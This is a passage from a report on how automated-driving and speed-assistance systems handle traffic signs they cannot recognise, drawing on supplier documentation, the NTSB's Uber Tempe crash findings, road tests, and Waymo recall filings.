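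| Someone has damaged or altered the sign | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) | Mitigate |
| The system reports a sign that isn't there | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) | Mitigate |
| The sign isn't registered in the system | 1 | 3 | 4 (moderate) | Watch |

An unlisted sign gets the weakest strategy in the table, although damaged signs and false reports have the same score. Carlton and Eshete don't explain the difference. They rate the likelihood of an unlisted sign as 1 (unlikely), and they recommend a full response plan only for high and critical risks. But Ertler and colleagues put the number of sign types in the world in the thousands, and many systems recognise a few hundred at most. If the likelihood were 2, the score would be 5 and the risk would need a full response plan. Carlton and Eshete expect developers to revise the scores and to allow for regional differences.

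Their description of this risk also assumes that the car's default is, in effect, to ignore a sign it doesn't recognise. They write that if a sign isn't registered, the vehicle won't recognise it and "will not respond accordingly", and they rate the impact as major.

For hidden and fallen signs, the profile recommends combining live sensor data with stored sign data. For signs held by road workers, it recommends better models and tests, which amounts to lengthening the taxonomy. If the system detects an error, it should alert the user by sight and sound. The profile also advises developers to document the limits of the system's knowledge and tell users about them. It asks how the model will handle "new or obscure traffic signs" but leaves the answer to the developer.

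### NVIDIA's labels for signs it can't fully identify

NVIDIA supplies carmakers with a sign classifier called SignNet. Its published list of European labels has several catch-all classes at different levels of detail. The list doesn't assign an action to any label, so the last column below gives examples of responses a carmaker might choose.

| SignNet label | NVIDIA's description, in short | A possible response |
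|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimitOther | Speed limit with an unidentified value | Check the map and don't accelerate |
| WarnOther | Warning of an unidentified type | Slow down slightly |
| OtherRestriction | Restriction of an unidentified type | Slow down and look for a clearer view |
| OtherGuide | Guide sign of an unclear class | Drive on |
| BackOfSign | Sign seen from behind | Drive on |
| Other | Sign of an unclear class | Depends on the road and the map |

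These labels resemble the fallback to sign families that Ruiz and Serrat tested, although NVIDIA trains the families as ordinary classes. "SpeedLimitOther" would suit the EU display, since the car could show an assumed limit with a question mark. The general "Other" label is less informative, because "unclear class" could mean that the sign is unreadable or that it isn't on the list.

NVIDIA's *SignNet US v2.0* (2020) lists similar labels for the American version. One is for lane-use signs of an unidentified type, and another is for unclear advisory speeds. The American version has 312 outputs but only 272 different labels, since several designs can share a label. NVIDIA marks that release for test and development only.

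Elsewhere, NVIDIA explains that SignNet learns to detect key features separately and then combines them into classes, which may help it recognise a speed-limit sign even when it can't read the number. The list of labels doesn't show how often that works, and NVIDIA gives no error rates for the catch-all labels there.

NVIDIA's demonstration software for SignNet finds signs, classifies them and draws the labels on a video. It doesn't track signs between frames, so NVIDIA warns that detections may flicker. A carmaker would have to add tracking and decide how the car responds. The newer European models cover more signs, with 232 labels compared with 159 in the version above, but the carmaker would still have to decide how the car responds to them.

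NVIDIA also has a speed-assistance system that reads signs live. NVIDIA's *Performing Live* argues against relying heavily on maps, because they may be outdated, link a sign to the wrong lane or register a limit only after the car has passed the sign. The same weaknesses apply when a car uses the map as its default action.

### FEV's rejection class and safety score

The engineering company FEV offers a classifier with an explicit "rejection" class. Its brochure *Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) describes a design that divides signs into groups of similar-looking signs and gives each group its own classifier. It then adds the rejection class, a confidence threshold and a set of rules. A second design uses separate classifiers for features such as shape, border, background, text and symbol. Rules could detect contradictions between these features, similar to the shape and colour checks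 of Kirchheim and Ortmeier.

FEV also proposes training for safety, not only accuracy. Engineers first do a hazard analysis and weight each kind of misclassification by its danger. They combine the weights with the number of errors to get a safety score, train the network repeatedly with different settings, and keep the version with the best score. A network that confuses two parking signs could then score better than one that makes fewer errors but misses stop signs.

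The company says that this reduces dangerous misclassifications and allows it to quantify safety in compliance with ISO/PAS 8800. The brochure contains no test results to support the supplier's claims and no description of what the car does with a rejected sign. The engineers need to know this before they can set the weights, because the consequences of a rejection depend on the default action.

### What carmakers describe to drivers

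Carmakers' descriptions focus on signs the system has recognised. Carlton and Eshete summarise three systems as they worked in 2023, including Ford's and Volvo's. Ford's cruise control lowered the car's speed when it found a limit below the speed the driver had set, and returned to the set speed after a new sign. Volvo's system displayed the limit and could warn a driver who exceeded it. Neither summary describes a response to a sign the system can't name. If Ford's system missed a lower limit, the cruise control would presumably hold the car's current speed.

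Tesla was testing a more cautious design for traffic lights and stop signs. With the feature on, the car slowed for every traffic light it detected, even a green one, and stopped at the line unless the driver confirmed that it should continue. Because stopping was the default, the design didn't rely on the car identifying green lights correctly, but it caused many unnecessary slowdowns. Applying the same rule to every sign labelled "other" would work badly, since the car would also slow for advertisements and parking signs.

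EU law requires the owner's manual to explain, at least, that the actual speed limit applies whatever the system shows and that the driver remains responsible for obeying it. The manual must also cover any need to set the country by hand and to install regular updates. The delegated regulation doesn't require it to list the signs that the car can't recognise or to explain what the car does when it meets one.

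## Crashes, incidents and field reports involving unrecognised objects and signs

The best-documented crash involving an "other" label concerned a pedestrian rather than a sign. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with a backup operator behind the wheel, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. From the software's records, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could list nearly every label the car gave her. Evidence about signs is much less detailed. It comes mostly from road tests that count errors and from recall filings that describe a failure in a few lines.

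### How the Uber car treated "other" objects

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The software predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal, which depended on the label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane.

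The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and didn't count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also left the object's tracking history out of its next prediction. An object whose label kept changing could therefore cross several lanes while the software repeatedly treated it as stationary.

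| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
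| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work, and the software detected an emergency.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even when it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Removing the "other" label would therefore not have been enough to predict her path.

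### One second without braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

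If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the car could still have stopped within its own braking limits until a little over two seconds before impact, when it was about 40 metres away. Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, would have lowered the impact speed only to about 50 or 55 km/h. The wrong predictions in the preceding seconds therefore contributed more to the crash than the one second in which braking was suppressed.

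The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The probable cause does not mention the "other" label, but the NTSB separately found that Uber didn't adequately manage the risk of its software failing to classify pedestrians and predict their paths.

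The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

### What Uber changed

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the changes Uber had made by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let braking increase four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on.

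Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version would have identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she was crossing, and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The software also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

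Uber also told the investigators that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The new design might produce more false alarms on faster or busier roads.

### What the crash says about signs

Assuming that an unknown object is stationary is dangerous when the object is a person, but nearly all road signs are stationary. The danger with a sign is that the car may disobey it. A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is, but it can't obey a sign without some idea of what the sign means. Better motion prediction, which was central to Uber's changes, would therefore do little to help a car obey signs it doesn't recognise.

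The default action in Uber's software is relevant to sign recognition. The software treated "unknown" much like "harmless unless directly in the way", and ignoring every sign labelled "other" relies on a similar assumption. In both cases, the developers have let the car continue when it lacks information.

Sign recognition can lose tracking history in a similar way, when a tracker loses a sign and starts a new track. Edge-TSR's lock has nearly the opposite weakness, because it keeps an old label. Uber's change suggests that it is better to store what the sensors measured separately from the label. For a sign, that could be its position, shape and any readable text, which remain useful when the label changes.

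Uber also relied on the operator to intervene in Tempe, and she was not watching the road when she needed to. Driver assistance similarly depends on a person noticing the signs that the software rejects.

### Speed-limit errors in three new cars

In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the speed-limit displays of three cars by driving them for about 4,500 miles (7,200 km) on ordinary roads. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports two scores for each car. The first is the share of the distance over which the car displayed the correct limit, a measure that EU approval tests also use. The second is the share of speed-limit changes after which the car displayed the correct limit.

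| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The scores differ because a car can miss a change and correct itself soon afterwards. Suppose the limit changes every kilometre, and after one change in four the car shows the wrong limit for 300 metres. It would be right for 92.5% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. The score by changes is a better measure of safety, since a missed drop from 60 to 30 matters most in the first few hundred metres.

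Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that an error could mean that the car identified the new limit incorrectly or didn't identify it at all, so neither score can show whether these cars should reject more signs or fewer. The results also cover only three models, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

All three cars displayed speed limits that don't exist in UK law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warns that a car could brake or accelerate sharply if its cruise control follows such readings (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out any limit that isn't on the national list.

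That filter is a simple form of rejection, and it would barely reduce coverage, because no legal speed limit has those values. It wouldn't catch a legal but wrong limit, such as a 40 from a neighbouring road.

The BMW made fewer mistakes than the Tesla, but each may have been more dangerous if the cruise control acted on it. Al-Ani said that the Tesla's wrong speed limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much further out.

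### Unread and misread signs in Australia

Older Australian trials partly supply the missing distinction, because they recorded whether each car failed to notice an electronic speed sign, misread it or read it correctly. *NSW partially automated vehicle trials* (2018), from the toll-road operator Transurban, describes tests of ten cars from nine manufacturers on Sydney's motorways, covering 7,110 km.

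The cars usually either read an electronic sign correctly or failed to detect it, and very rarely showed the wrong number. Every car missed some signs, and signs on tunnel walls were harder to read than overhead ones. A catch-all class can't help when a car fails to detect a sign.

Transurban warns that its figures are indicative and not statistically significant. It counted only signs that changed the limit, and the observers often couldn't tell whether a displayed limit came from the camera or from a map, so some apparent sign readings may have been map data.

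A similar trial in Queensland used seven cars over 5,500 km. According to iMOVE Australia (2020), the cars misread or couldn't read electronic speed signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% of the time in a tunnel. These figures combine misreadings with failures to read, so they can't confirm the Sydney pattern. Both trials are too old to show how well current cars read electronic signs, although the Tesla in Thatcham's test still had trouble with LED speed signs.

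Australian and New Zealand road agencies have also considered changing the signs. Austroads' *Investigating variable speed limit signs readability* (2020) announced technical criteria for making electronic signs easier for cameras to read. That could reduce the number of unread signs without changing the car's rejection rule.

### Correct readings of signs that didn't apply

In Sydney, the cars also read some signs correctly but applied them to the wrong road. They picked up limits from exit ramps, parallel roads and bus lanes. Buses there carry a 40 km/h sign on the back window, labelled as applying when the bus's lights are flashing. The trial cars often treated this as the motorway's limit even when the lights were off.

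Rejecting unfamiliar signs wouldn't prevent this, since the 40 sign is on every Australian car's list and the software reads it correctly. The software also has to work out which road and which vehicles the sign applies to, or read the smaller text below it. In an unverified online account, one driver describes an error of the same kind, in which a Tesla braked hard on a British main road for a 50 sign, although a plate under it showed that the limit began half a mile ahead.

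One car in the Sydney trials also slowed needlessly, apparently because its map was out of date. It slowed by itself at a place where long-term roadworks had ended and the temporary signs were gone.

False readings may also lead drivers to turn the system off. The German motoring club ADAC says in *Mehr Sicherheit durch intelligente Fahrerassistenzsysteme* that frequent recognition errors cause many false warnings, which lead more drivers to deactivate speed assistance, but it gives no sample size. VOL.AT's *ÖAMTC Analysis* describes an Austrian survey of 228 drivers in which 65% of frequent drivers and 45% of infrequent drivers had experienced malfunctions, but the question covered driver assistance in general.

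If false warnings are the main reason drivers switch speed warnings off, rejecting doubtful signs could keep more systems in use, because the car doesn't have to warn about a limit it hasn't recognised. But drivers might also lose patience with a display that is often blank, which none of these sources tested.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, so its cars can't rely on a driver to read a sign they miss. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, is extended.

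In 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had already opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes these events to a software update rather than a failure to read the stop arm. According to the filing, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, then set off again too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. After the update in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, the software sometimes determined that a car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle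 and should move.

The cars responded to the bus, but a competing rule then overrode that response. The filing describes no failure of sign recognition. A better "other" class would not have fixed the problem, and even a perfect sign classifier might have made no difference.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district recorded another violation on 1 December. The filing doesn't explain that violation, which may have had a different cause.

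### Waymo cars and freeway closures

A later recall involved sign recognition. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and then entered planned freeway construction zones.

"Did not recognize" could mean that the detector missed the signs, that the classifier gave them the wrong name, or that the classifier labelled them "other" and the car then ignored them. The filing doesn't specify which of these happened, or whether Waymo's software has a catch-all class for signs. A cautious default action would help only in the third case, where the system detects a sign but doesn't assign it to a known class.

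On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The account mentions cones but no signs, so it doesn't establish that sign recognition played a part.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, and it slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. This cautious default doesn't depend on identifying a particular sign. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help.

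All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

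Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It is unclear whether the cars on Route 101 missed a sign, misread one, or recognised the closure and drove in for another reason.

Potter also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Drivers are expected to understand from the police cars' behaviour that they should stay behind, so a sign classifier can't help, however many signs it can recognise.

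Another Waymo recall shows that a car can detect a hazard and still respond inadequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the company's cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Slowing down is often a sensible response to an unknown sign, but it wouldn't be enough if the sign closed a flooded road.

### Why these cases don't give a crash rate

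A case report can show that a failure is possible and sometimes explain how it happened. The Tempe records are good evidence that a harmful rule for "other" objects can remain in a car on public roads. They can't show how often such a rule causes harm, because they cover one crash with several contributing causes.

The Waymo filings have a similar limit. They describe 13 cars entering construction zones in April and May, but not how many closures the fleet handled correctly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The school-bus filing gives the number of citations but not how often the cars stopped properly for buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include those rates.

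Case reports also favour visible failures. Nobody files a report when a car correctly ignores a sticker that a closed-set classifier would have called a stop sign, but a car that drives into a closed road may appear on the news. A collection of incidents can therefore make rejection look worse than it is. It can also miss harm from rejection, since an investigator without access to the software's records may never learn that the car had labelled a sign "other".

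No published study appears to compare crash rates with and without sign rejection. The simulations by Volvo and Uber come closest to comparing two designs in the same situation, but they cover only one crash, which involved a pedestrian rather than a sign, and both companies had a part in it.

Comparing crash rates directly would require a very large fleet. Suppose cars that ignore unrecognised signs have one crash per 10 million km as a result, and slowing down halves that rate. After 200 million km with each design, the expected totals would be 20 and 10 crashes, and that difference could still be due to chance. Developers could learn more quickly by counting more common events, such as entries into closed roads, speeding and needless hard braking. They would have to run both designs on similar roads and record what the car did after each rejected sign.
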